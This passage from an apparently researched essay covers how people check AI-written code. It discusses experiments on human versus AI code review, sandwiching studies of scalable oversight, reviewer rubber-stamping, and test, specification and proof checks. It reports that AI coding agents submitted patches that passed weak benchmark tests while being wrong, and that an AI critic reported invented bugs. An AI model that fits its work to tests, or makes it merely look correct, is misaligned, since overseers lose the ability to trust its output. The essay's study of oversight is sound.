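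### Experiments with AI-assisted reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) is an early comparison of code critiques by people, by a model, and by the two together. The model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Some wrote their own, while others started from CriticGPT's and could edit it.

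CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors working alone. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique covered the serious problems much better than contractors working alone, but no better than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than contractors working alone.

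The people in these teams therefore improved precision and added little to recall. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, and secondarily to not knowing certain things, such as particular Python libraries. They acknowledged that some people could surely outperform the models. The programs were also short, and there were no other files to consult.

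Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, looked more closely at how an AI review changes what people do. They had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a review by ChatGPT in another third, and started from a review that identified every planted problem in the rest. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatic.

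| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average and concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those who worked alone looked in more varied places.

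ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems, and developers working alone found about 50%. If developers had searched just as hard after reading ChatGPT's review, and their misses had been independent of its misses, their total would have been about 71%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the misses, it would have been 59%. Their total with the review was still 50%, so the review seems to have replaced some of their own searching.

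The experiment had only 24 reviews of each type, and the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Most of the planted problems affected maintainability rather than what the program did. A current AI reviewer would find more problems than ChatGPT did in 2024, which would raise the team's total but might give people even less reason to search for themselves.

Developers may prefer to have an AI review the code first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, an AI assistant gave them a summary and possible problems at the start. For the other, it only answered their questions. Most preferred the first arrangement, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Some who knew the code well preferred to ask questions,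 and one worried that focusing on the AI's suggestions would lead them to miss other problems. The researchers collected opinions but did not count defects, so we don't know which arrangement worked better.

Evidence from everyday use is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many AI comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than they adopted from human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did.

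The 2026 experiments by Butler and colleagues and by Khojah and colleagues did not test whether an AI review helps. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written changes.

### Sandwiching

AI safety researchers have studied the same problem outside software. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, which uses tasks that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the model, and experts then mark the result. If the non-experts do nearly as well as experts would, their way of working with the model might also work on tasks that no expert can mark.

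Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested people working with a model on multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge and reading comprehension. People who could chat with the model did better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. On factual questions, people exchanged fewer messages with the model when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly (an average of 4.5 versus 5.6, and 3.6 versus 5.8 in a replication).

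Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can do better than either the people or the model alone, but only while people know things the model doesn't. The message counts don't prove that people used it, because people may also talk longer about hard questions, and the reading questions showed no such pattern.

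They then ran two experiments with questions that most participants were unlikely to know anything about, drawn from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions. For each question, they guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. The researchers had already asked the model the same questions directly, and it got exactly three of each person's four right. People's guesses were 55% correct and their final answers 71%, below the model's 75%.

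The formula for overruling explains the shortfall. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, or 38%. The totals imply that they also gave the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it had been right, or 18%. The first rate is about twice the second, but it needed to be more than three times as high. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model supported the right answer during the chat, so those successes owed little to the participants.

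Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They shifted less towards the model's answer and were more often right when that answer was wrong. Their final score was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit. The benefit when the model was wrong came from an exploratory analysis, so that result needs to be replicated.

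In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. The lists didn't help. People who had them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

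Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. So did people offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A code reviewer could make the same mistake by checking that the AI described a function accurately and then concluding that the whole change is correct.

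A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the result suggests that good researchers may do worse when they start from an AI's answer.

These experiments used old models, and their questions had only two possible answers. A code reviewer can also run the program, which gives her evidence the participants lacked.

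### Dividing the work

The results suggest that a human reviewer should read a change before she sees the AI's findings, at least when she is likely to know something the AI doesn't. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order but did not test it. She should finish her own search and submit her comments before the AI's appear, because asking her only for a first impression probably isn't enough. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments gave an initial guess before they saw the model's answer, and they still deferred to it.

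This takes time, and she loses the help that developers at WirelessCar valued on unfamiliar code. As a compromise, she could start with the requirements and an AI-written outline that shows which parts of the program the change affects but lists no suspected defects. The outline might still steer her, but probably less than a list of findings would. If she has no special knowledge to add, she may as well start from the AI's review.

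The team should also reserve some questions for her. In the payroll case, she could answer these in writing before she opens the AI's review:

- Which rule in the overtime agreement does this change implement, and what does that rule say about a shift that crosses midnight?
- Which employees would be paid wrongly if the change were wrong, and how would the payroll office find out?
- Could someone on the team safely edit this code next month?

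She should answer the first question from the agreement itself, because an AI summary might leave out the midnight rule. The right questions will change as models improve. Once the agreement is in the repository, a model may apply it more reliably than she does, and the team can test this with seeded defects.

When the AI approves a change, she can still ask it for the best argument against the change. This borrows from the experiment with two arguments and is much simpler than a formal debate between models. The AI may well invent a weak objection, so she should check its answer before relying on it.

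The rules for overruling can depend on which mistake would do more harm. I would let the human reviewer block any change the AI has approved, provided she gives a specific case the author can test, such as a night shift and the pay it should produce. Approving a change the AI has rejected should require more evidence, showing either that the AI's example doesn't fail or that the behavior the AI expects isn't a requirement. If she doesn't understand the objection, she should ask for a demonstration or another reviewer.

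People also need to learn when they were right to overrule the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. It found tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did better in studies that told participants how their answers had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies might explain the results. But a team that already seeds defects can provide feedback with little extra work, by telling reviewers the results soon after each test.

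### Signs of rubber-stamping

A reviewer is rubber-stamping when she approves changes without judging them herself. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety. Pressure to produce more code adds to this risk. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company where an order to double output with AI increased the review load to match, and AI review largely replaced human review.

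Studies disagree about whether human oversight is weakening. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. But it cites another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. It also found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had used the agent, so a recorded human review may not be independent.

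Counting later bug fixes doesn't settle the matter either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company with a mandate to double output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than in the week after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. The study could not link fixes to the changes that had caused the bugs.

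A team can watch for several warning signs, but each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Approvals rise and comments fall | The author has improved |
| She approves a long change within a minute | She read it earlier |
| She comments only on lines the AI mentioned | The other lines have no defects |
| She accepts nearly all of the AI's findings | The findings are nearly all right |
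| She finds nothing after clean AI reviews | There was nothing left to find |

A team can use seeded defects to test whether a human reviewer misses the same defects as the AI because the AI's clean review makes her less careful, or because she would have missed them anyway. The team collects defects that its AI reviewer has missed and shows her a random half with the AI's clean review and the other half with no AI review. If she finds 24 of 40 without the AI's review but only 12 of 40 with it, the clean reviews are making her less careful. The team can also add a few false findings to the AI's comments on correct changes and count how many she accepts.

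## Checking requirements, tests and proofs instead of the code

If tests with seeded defects show that a human reviewer adds little to an AI review, her time may be better spent on something other than the code. One proposal is for her to check the requirements before a model writes the software, and afterwards check the evidence that the software meets them. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) describes a shift from reviewing diffs to reviewing plans, constraints and acceptance criteria. Among respondents in its survey who still required a person to review every line of AI code, 38% were spending more time on review than before.

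Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* turns the idea into a procedure. The person who wants a change describes the problem to Claude, which writes it up. Once a product owner accepts the write-up, Claude drafts a specification, which the product owner also reviews. An engineer then approves a plan that lists the files to change and the tests that will verify the change. Claude writes the code and the tests, and agents review them. People review code only where it is regulated or critical.

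A model writes nearly every document in this procedure. If it misunderstands the request, the specification, code and tests may all contain the same mistake and still agree with each other. The procedure therefore depends on people catching mistakes in the specifications and evidence when they would have missed those mistakes in the code.

### A refund, specified four ways

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy buy a $100 gift together. Ana pays $50, Ben $30 and Cy $20. The shop later refunds part of the price, and a function splits the refund among them.

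A shop might ask an AI to write a program to "split each refund among the people who paid." A program that gives everyone an equal share meets this requirement, but if Ana is one of three buyers and paid half the price, she gets back only a third of the refund. The shop should have added "in proportion to what each person paid, to the cent."

An example test puts this in a form that a computer can check. For instance, a refund of $10.00 should give Ana $5.00, Ben $3.00 and Cy $2.00. A program that splits the refund equally fails this test. A program that rounds each share to the nearest cent passes, but it is still wrong. If three people paid equal amounts, it splits a $10.00 refund into three shares of $3.33, so the customers get a cent too little. It splits a $20.00 refund into three shares of $6.67, so the shop pays a cent too much.

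A property is a rule that must hold for every input. Here the shares must add up to the refund, and no share may be negative. In property-based testing, a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs, runs the program on each and reports any input whose result breaks a rule. Nobody has to work out the right shares in advance. The program can also check the same properties on every real refund and alert someone before it pays out a wrong total.

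The tool would soon find the missing cent. A common repair is to round every share except the last and give the last person whatever remains, so the total is always right. But if four people paid equally and the refund is 2 cents, each exact share is half a cent, which rounds up to 1. The first three people get a cent each, and the last one gets 2 − 3 = −1 cents. The second property rules this out, but the tool will find the case only if it tries unusual inputs, not just large refunds among a few people who paid similar amounts.

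Another program rounds every share down and gives all the leftover cents to the first person. It passes the example test and satisfies both properties on every input, so more property testing can't expose the flaw. With three people, it misplaces at most two cents. But suppose 1,000 people paid equally and the refund is $9.99. Each share is 0.999 of a cent, which rounds down to zero, so the first person gets the whole $9.99.

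The missing rule is that each share must be close to the exact one. In a formal specification, let R be the refund in cents, pᵢ what person i paid, P the total they all paid, and sᵢ the share that person i receives, in whole cents:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = R

|sᵢ × P − R × pᵢ| < P, for every person i

The second line requires each share to be less than a cent away from the exact share, R × pᵢ / P. It also rules out negative shares, because a whole number greater than −1 can't be negative. The specification assumes that no payment or refund is negative and that the total paid is more than zero.

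A program can meet this specification and still pay the wrong people. Suppose Ana disputed her payment and her bank has already returned her $50. If the list of payments still includes hers, the function will pay her again while satisfying both lines of the specification. The function could also write everyone's card number to a log and still meet the specification, which restricts only the shares.

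### Comparing a new program with an old one

An older program can supply the expected results. In comparison testing, also called differential testing, a team runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and investigates every difference. This works well for rewrites, where the new program should behave like the old one, but it also treats the old program's mistakes as correct. If the shop's old function loses a cent on $10.00, a new function that pays the full amount will look faulty. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a difference from a defect. The old program may return only one of several acceptable answers, or the test may use an input that the requirement doesn't cover.

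The strictest version of this check requires the old and new code to produce identical output. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to move parts of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to the Rust language, and who required the two versions' output to match byte for byte. The developer reported no regressions (things that used to work and no longer do) in about 25,000 lines of code. These parts suited the method because they turn one text into another and already had extensive tests.

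Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was a much larger test. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The change added about a million lines, and he read many of them but relied mainly on two other checks.

The first was Bun's existing test suite, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test either version without changes. The second was the old source code, which two Claude reviewers compared with the new code. Sumner merged the rewrite once every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running. That confirmation is worth copying. Wu and colleagues cite an older study of automatic repairs in which a patched PHP interpreter was used to help decide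 whether its own tests passed.

By July, people had found 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, so a reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would see a match. For example, Bun's `assert` in Zig ran the code inside it in every build, but Rust's `debug_assert!` skips that code in release builds. In one place, the skipped code included a step that live reloading needed.

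In another case, Claude left a placeholder value in the code that cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test reached the new limit, but real projects did. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

The tests also contained assumptions about the old program. One passed only if Bun returned an error when given a file with 25,000 nested tables, because the old parser would run out of memory at that depth. The Rust parser needed less memory, so it read the file and failed the test.

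Nineteen regressions are few for a rewrite of this size, and Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the new version since June with little trouble. But Bun had not yet made its first full release in Rust, so users probably found more later. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, which shows how much the original tests had missed.

GitHub moved more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes porting the software that runs its Copilot agents to 800,000 lines of Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks for roughly $120,000, and that nobody read all of it. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that GitHub used automated tests and human review, and kept shipping releases while it merged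 the port in 128 pull requests.

That is an average of more than 6,000 lines per pull request, about 40 times as long as the longest change in the security experiments. Reviewers can't have read many of these as closely as the participants read theirs, so the tests and the working old program must have done much of the checking. Porting gradually helps because the remaining old code keeps using each new part and may fail if that part behaves differently. Differences that neither the tests nor the old code trigger can still reach users.

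Even an excellent test suite can't replace real-world use. Chacon had agents work on a new version of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, until it passed over 99% of the more than 42,000 tests in Git's own suite, but he still warns that it is "not tested."

Rewrites are becoming more common. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) also lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. But most changes add or alter behavior, and for those, reviewers can use the old program only to check whether everything else stayed the same.

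### How much passing tests can miss

The tests in SWE-bench Verified were written for each project's own fix, so they may miss mistakes in other fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen these tests in two stages. The model first wrote tests for the code that each official fix affected, including lines that no test had run. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, along with new tests to reject them.

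The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from 30 leading agents. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

One task changed how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret." Twenty-five patches did not convert the password to text, so they passed that test but failed when the password was a number. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but overlooked others.

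Running more lines of code helped only a little. The first new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks, and adding tests aimed at lines they had not run raised the number to 198. Using the deliberately wrong fixes raised it to 251.

A team can try this on its own tests by asking a model for wrong programs that pass them all, like the faulty refund programs above. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each task whose tests they strengthened. They had an official fix to help them tell which programs were wrong, but on new work a person has to decide. This is often easy, because people who would never have noticed the fault in the code can still see that one person out of 1,000 shouldn't get the whole refund.

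### When the tests are too strict

Tests based on one correct program can reject other correct programs. Suppose the official refund function splits $10 among three people and gives the leftover cent to the first person. A test based on it might check for $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. A program that gives the cent to the last person would fail that test, although the requirement allows both.

Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found tests of this kind in 53, and repaired those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out those 53 tasks instead reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15% of the total.

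Their inspection didn't find every problem. Shen and colleagues, who used these tests in their experiment with AI reviewers, rechecked 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected and 30 that they had accepted. They judged eight of the rejected patches correct. Most of these had failed because a test required details such as a helper function's name or a message's wording. They also judged three of the accepted patches wrong, so the stronger tests were still too weak in places.

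The larger disagreement is about what each issue asked for. Without the 32 disputed patches from that experiment, only 20 of the original 60 remain. If the same one-third share held across the whole benchmark, the stronger tests would have found real faults in about 7% of passing patches instead of 20%. This is a rough estimate from one project.

The password task shows how the two figures can differ so much. The task was to change how Django passed on the password. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on whether Django has to accept a number as a password. Someone who knows Django can answer that without reading the patches, and the team can add the answer to the requirement. The proposal would give people this kind of work.

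Wu and colleagues recommend recording several facts about the tests behind any claim that a patch is correct. For the refund function, a reviewer could ask:

- Who wrote the tests, and could the author see them or their results while writing the code?
- Which cases do they cover, and do these include tiny refunds and large groups?
- Did the expected shares come from the requirement, the old program or the model that wrote the code?
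- Did every test run, or did some skip or time out?
- Who decided what was right when the program and a test disagreed?

Hiding the tests until the code is finished prevents the author from fitting the code to them, but it doesn't correct a shared misunderstanding.

### What a proof guarantees

Tests check code on only some inputs. In formal verification, the author supplies the code, a formal specification and a proof that the code meets the specification for all inputs, and a computer checks the proof.

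A correct refund program can round every share down, then hand out the leftover cents one at a time to the people who lost the largest fractions of a cent. The proof that it meets the specification goes like this:

1. The exact shares add up to the refund, so the leftover cents equal the sum of the fractions that people lost.
2. Each person lost less than a cent. If there are any leftover cents, there are therefore fewer of them than people who lost something.
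3. Each leftover cent can go to a different person who lost something. She ends up less than a cent above her exact share, and everyone else is less than a cent below theirs or exactly right.
4. The program hands out all the leftover cents, so the shares add up to the refund.

In the $9.99 case, 999 people get a cent each and one gets nothing.

A person can follow these four steps, but a proof about a large program can be far too long to read. In Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. As long as the kernel works properly, people don't need to trust the proof's author, whether a person or a model, or judge how persuasive the explanation is. Dafny and Verus, two other systems for verifying programs, rely on automatic solvers for much of the work, so people have to trust more software.

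The checker guarantees that the code meets the specification under the stated assumptions. People still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want and whether the assumptions are true. An author could make the refund proof easier by assuming that everyone paid the same amount, and the checker would accept the proof. If two assumptions contradict each other, any program can be proved to meet the specification. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof or add an unproved assumption, so the team should have Lean list these. The proof covers only the author's model of the computer and the outside software, so a fault in the payment network could still send the money to the wrong account.

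*Vericoding* means having a model write both the code and the proof for a given formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported these results:

| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Restore missing proof hints in Dafny programs (782 tasks) | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Write verified Dafny code (157 tasks) | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Write verified Rust code with Verus (about the same set) | 30.7% | 46.8% |
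| Write verified Lean code (4,006 tasks) | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The first task is easier because the model receives a program and only has to complete its proof. The sets also differ in difficulty, so the Lean and Verus figures don't show which system is easier to use.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a May 2026 thesis, compares the 89% on the first task with about 68% when that test was new. It also notes that the test doesn't cover repairing specifications or building proofs across a whole codebase. All the figures in the table come from 2025 models such as GPT-5, so current models can probably do much better.

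A low success rate is also less dangerous here than in AI review. When a model fails to prove its code correct, the checker rejects the proof, so the team loses time and money but doesn't accept wrong code. The team can then try another model or use tests instead.

### Checking a theorem's statement

Mathematicians can already check a short statement instead of a long AI-written argument. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be given true or false values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways, each of which sets one variable to true or false.

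The hypothesis was that, for n variables, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Refuting it requires a method that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

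With a checked proof, a mathematician can find out whether the hypothesis is false without following the argument. She reads the final statement and the definitions it depends on, checking that the file defines 3-SAT in the usual way, requires the method to be right for every list of conditions, and counts steps in a standard way. If one "step" could include any amount of computation, a trivial method would look fast, and the theorem would be true but useless. She also checks that the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions. She may still want a simpler proof to understand why the result is true.

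Software requirements are usually harder to state. Thousands of researchers have used the definitions of 3-SAT and running time over decades, so an odd version would stand out. But no textbook defines who counts as a payer at a particular shop. The shop might need separate rules for gift cards, fees, foreign currencies and disputed payments, and it might change them next month. The people who know these rules often work outside software.

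Some requirements aren't written down. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) points out that an old codebase no longer fully describes how its system behaves, because other teams depend on expectations recorded elsewhere. For example, the shop's accounting program might rely on the shares arriving in the order people paid. The formal specification above has no such rule, so a verified function could return the shares in a different order and break the accounts.

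### Do people misread specifications too?

People misread specifications too, and the history of SWE-ABS is some evidence of this. People had screened the original benchmark for fair tests, but Yu and colleagues still found many weak ones. Yu's team then inspected its own stronger tests by hand, and Shen and colleagues found mistakes in a small sample of them. Both teams had an official fix to compare against, which a product owner reviewing a specification for something new does not have.

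Formal notation can hide mistakes especially well. Suppose a model writes the second line of the refund specification as

|sᵢ × P − R × pᵢ| < n × P

where n is the number of people. The extra letter allows each share to be almost n cents away from the exact one. The program that gives the first person all $9.99 meets this specification, and a checker would accept a proof of it. A reviewer could easily miss one letter.

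A specification also isn't always shorter than the code. The refund function would take about ten lines, and its specification, including the assumptions, takes nearly half as many. The saving is larger for a program with a simple purpose but complicated code, such as one that sorts a list very quickly. It also grows over time, because an author can rewrite the code many times without changing the specification.

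A better answer to the objection is that people can do more than read a specification to check it. A model can search for a program that meets the specification but gives a strange result, then show that result to the reviewer. Even if she overlooks the extra n, she will notice one person receiving everyone's refund. Someone who hasn't seen the specification can also write a few expected results from the original request. A different model could do this more cheaply, although it might misunderstand the request in the same way.

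The experiments on what reviewers miss used code, so they don't show how much better people do with specifications. A team could test this with seeded defects, giving one group of reviewers the faulty refund code, a second group the specification with the extra n, and a third group the same specification plus the shares it would allow for ten unusual refunds. If the second group found the defect no more often than the first, reading specifications would save time at best. If the third group did much better than the second, the team should show reviewers concrete results whenever it asks them to approve a specification.

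## Using experts from other fields to check what software does

An accountant or a nurse who can't read a program's code can often check the program by judging its results, as a payroll clerk does when she works out one payslip by hand. This works if the expert can assess the results and has some reason to think the cases she checked resemble the rest.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a payroll clerk checks 300 randomly chosen payslips and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all payslips were wrong, she would have had only a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true error rate is probably below 1%. But a company that issues 100,000 payslips a year could still get several hundred wrong. Random checks also tend to miss defects in rare cases, such as night shifts on public holidays, so she should pick some unusual cases on purpose. She has to repeat the checks when the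 program changes.

### Cases that make a mistake visible

A computer can help choose the cases. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) asked 11 people who couldn't program to pick the right database query for each of 240 questions in English. OpenAI's Codex wrote the candidate queries, and the participants saw only the queries' results.

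One task was to list the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. The mistake is hard to see in the code. But if Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, the query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both.

The system looked for small databases like this one, on which the likeliest candidates gave different results. After each answer, it updated the probability that each candidate was right. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and people choose the right result 90% of the time. If someone chooses the second candidate's result, its probability rises to

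0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

A database on which both candidates gave the same result would have taught the system nothing, however carefully the person studied it.

The non-programmers' answers led to the right query for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The database experts who originally wrote queries for these questions were also right 75% of the time. The researchers used the same interface to establish the correct answers, which may have favored their method.

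In a simulation where the person never made mistakes, the chosen databases led to the right query 91% of the time. The benchmark's own sample databases did so 86% of the time, though they held 33,295 records on average and the chosen ones only about 10. An expert can therefore learn more from a few well-chosen records than from a large ordinary database. But the method can only choose among the candidate queries, so if they all contain the same mistake, no database will expose it by making their results differ.

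### An insulin calculator

Medicine provides a good example of what an expert adds. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, tested 46 apps for people with diabetes. A clinician and a second reviewer independently tried each app from the outside, with ordinary, extreme and missing values. The apps used roughly this formula:

dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate factor + (glucose − target) / sensitivity factor

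The first part of the dose covers the meal and the second corrects the patient's blood glucose. Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and one unit lowers her glucose by 2 mmol/L (millimoles per liter). She is about to eat 60 grams, her glucose is 9 and her target is 6. Her dose is 60/10 + (9 − 6)/2 = 7.5 units.

A diabetes nurse can work this out by hand. She also knows what should happen in less common cases, each of which can reveal a different defect.

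| Defect (invented figures) | Case that reveals it | What the nurse expects | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores negative corrections | Glucose is 4, below the target | 5 units | 6 units |
| Treats a missing reading as zero | Glucose is left blank | A request for the reading | 3 units |
| Converts glucose and target to mg/dL, but not the sensitivity factor | The original case | 7.5 units | 33 units |
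| Leaves an old answer on the screen | The meal changes to 20 grams | 3.5 units | 7.5 units |
| Ignores insulin that is still working | Same readings soon after another dose | Less than 7.5 units | 7.5 units |

Huckvale and colleagues found problems like these in real apps. Thirteen apps treated a missing glucose reading as zero, and six failed to reduce the meal dose when glucose was below target. Of the 19 apps with a button for calculating the dose, 14 left the old dose on the screen after the user changed an input. In all, 31 of the 46 apps could recommend an inappropriate dose even if the user entered everything correctly.

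The researchers knew the formula for 21 of the apps, and 18 of these followed it correctly when given complete, ordinary inputs. But 19 of the 21 could show a wrong or inappropriate dose. The clinician knew that a living patient can't have a glucose reading of zero, but a programmer who only compared the code with the formula could easily have approved many of these apps.

Many of the developers were hobbyists who had built an app for a relative or friend, so the defect rates are weak evidence of what a current model would write. The study is more useful as a guide to how such a check works and how much work it takes. Some problems appeared only after exhaustive testing, and every update needs another round. Experts may also know only their own country's conventions. Most of the German apps expected the carbohydrate factor as the inverse of the American form, and a nurse who had worked in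 only one country might not think to check.

Other defects wouldn't change any dose in the nurse's test. The app might have a security hole that lets a stranger download patients' readings, which she wouldn't notice while using the app as intended. It might have a race condition, which causes errors only when two operations overlap. If a phone and an insulin pump each save a dose at the same moment and one record overwrites the other, the app will undercount the patient's insulin. The nurse wouldn't trigger this by entering one case at a time. The app might also fail on an input she didn't try, such as a glucose reading of "high" instead of a number.

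She can still say that no stranger may ever see a patient's readings and that every injected dose must count towards the next calculation. The team can write these rules down as properties, like those for the refund program, and programmers, testing tools and AI reviewers can look for ways to break them.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Experts can't always work out the right answer, or may take too long to do so, which is known as the test-oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to solve it with specifications, older versions of a program and other sources. It concludes that when none of these is enough, a person has to judge the output, and that person's time becomes the bottleneck.

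Tax software is hard to check because the correct tax depends on a person's whole situation, and US tax law and its official guidance run to nearly 9,000 pages. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* that paying an accountant and a lawyer to work out thousands of test cases would be far too expensive.

Metamorphic testing partly avoids the need to know a program's correct output by checking how the output changes when the input changes. For example, if a person's taxable income rises and nothing else changes, her income tax before credits shouldn't fall. A tester can check this rule, called a metamorphic relation, by running the program with two incomes and comparing the results, without knowing the correct tax for either.

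A single relation may be too weak to expose a fault. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxpayer filing as single who owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on income from there to $47,150. On $20,000 she owes $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12% to all her income would calculate $2,400, but it would still pass the first test because its result rises with income.

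They therefore also check how quickly the tax rises. One test starts with an income below a tax threshold and compares the average rate on extra income from there to the threshold with the average rate from there to a point beyond it. The second rate should be higher.

| | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Tax on $11,600 | $1,160 | $1,392 |
| Tax on $20,000 | $2,168 | $2,400 |
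| Average rate on extra income, $10,000 to $11,600 | 10% | 12% |
| Average rate on extra income, $10,000 to $20,000 | 11.7% | 12% |

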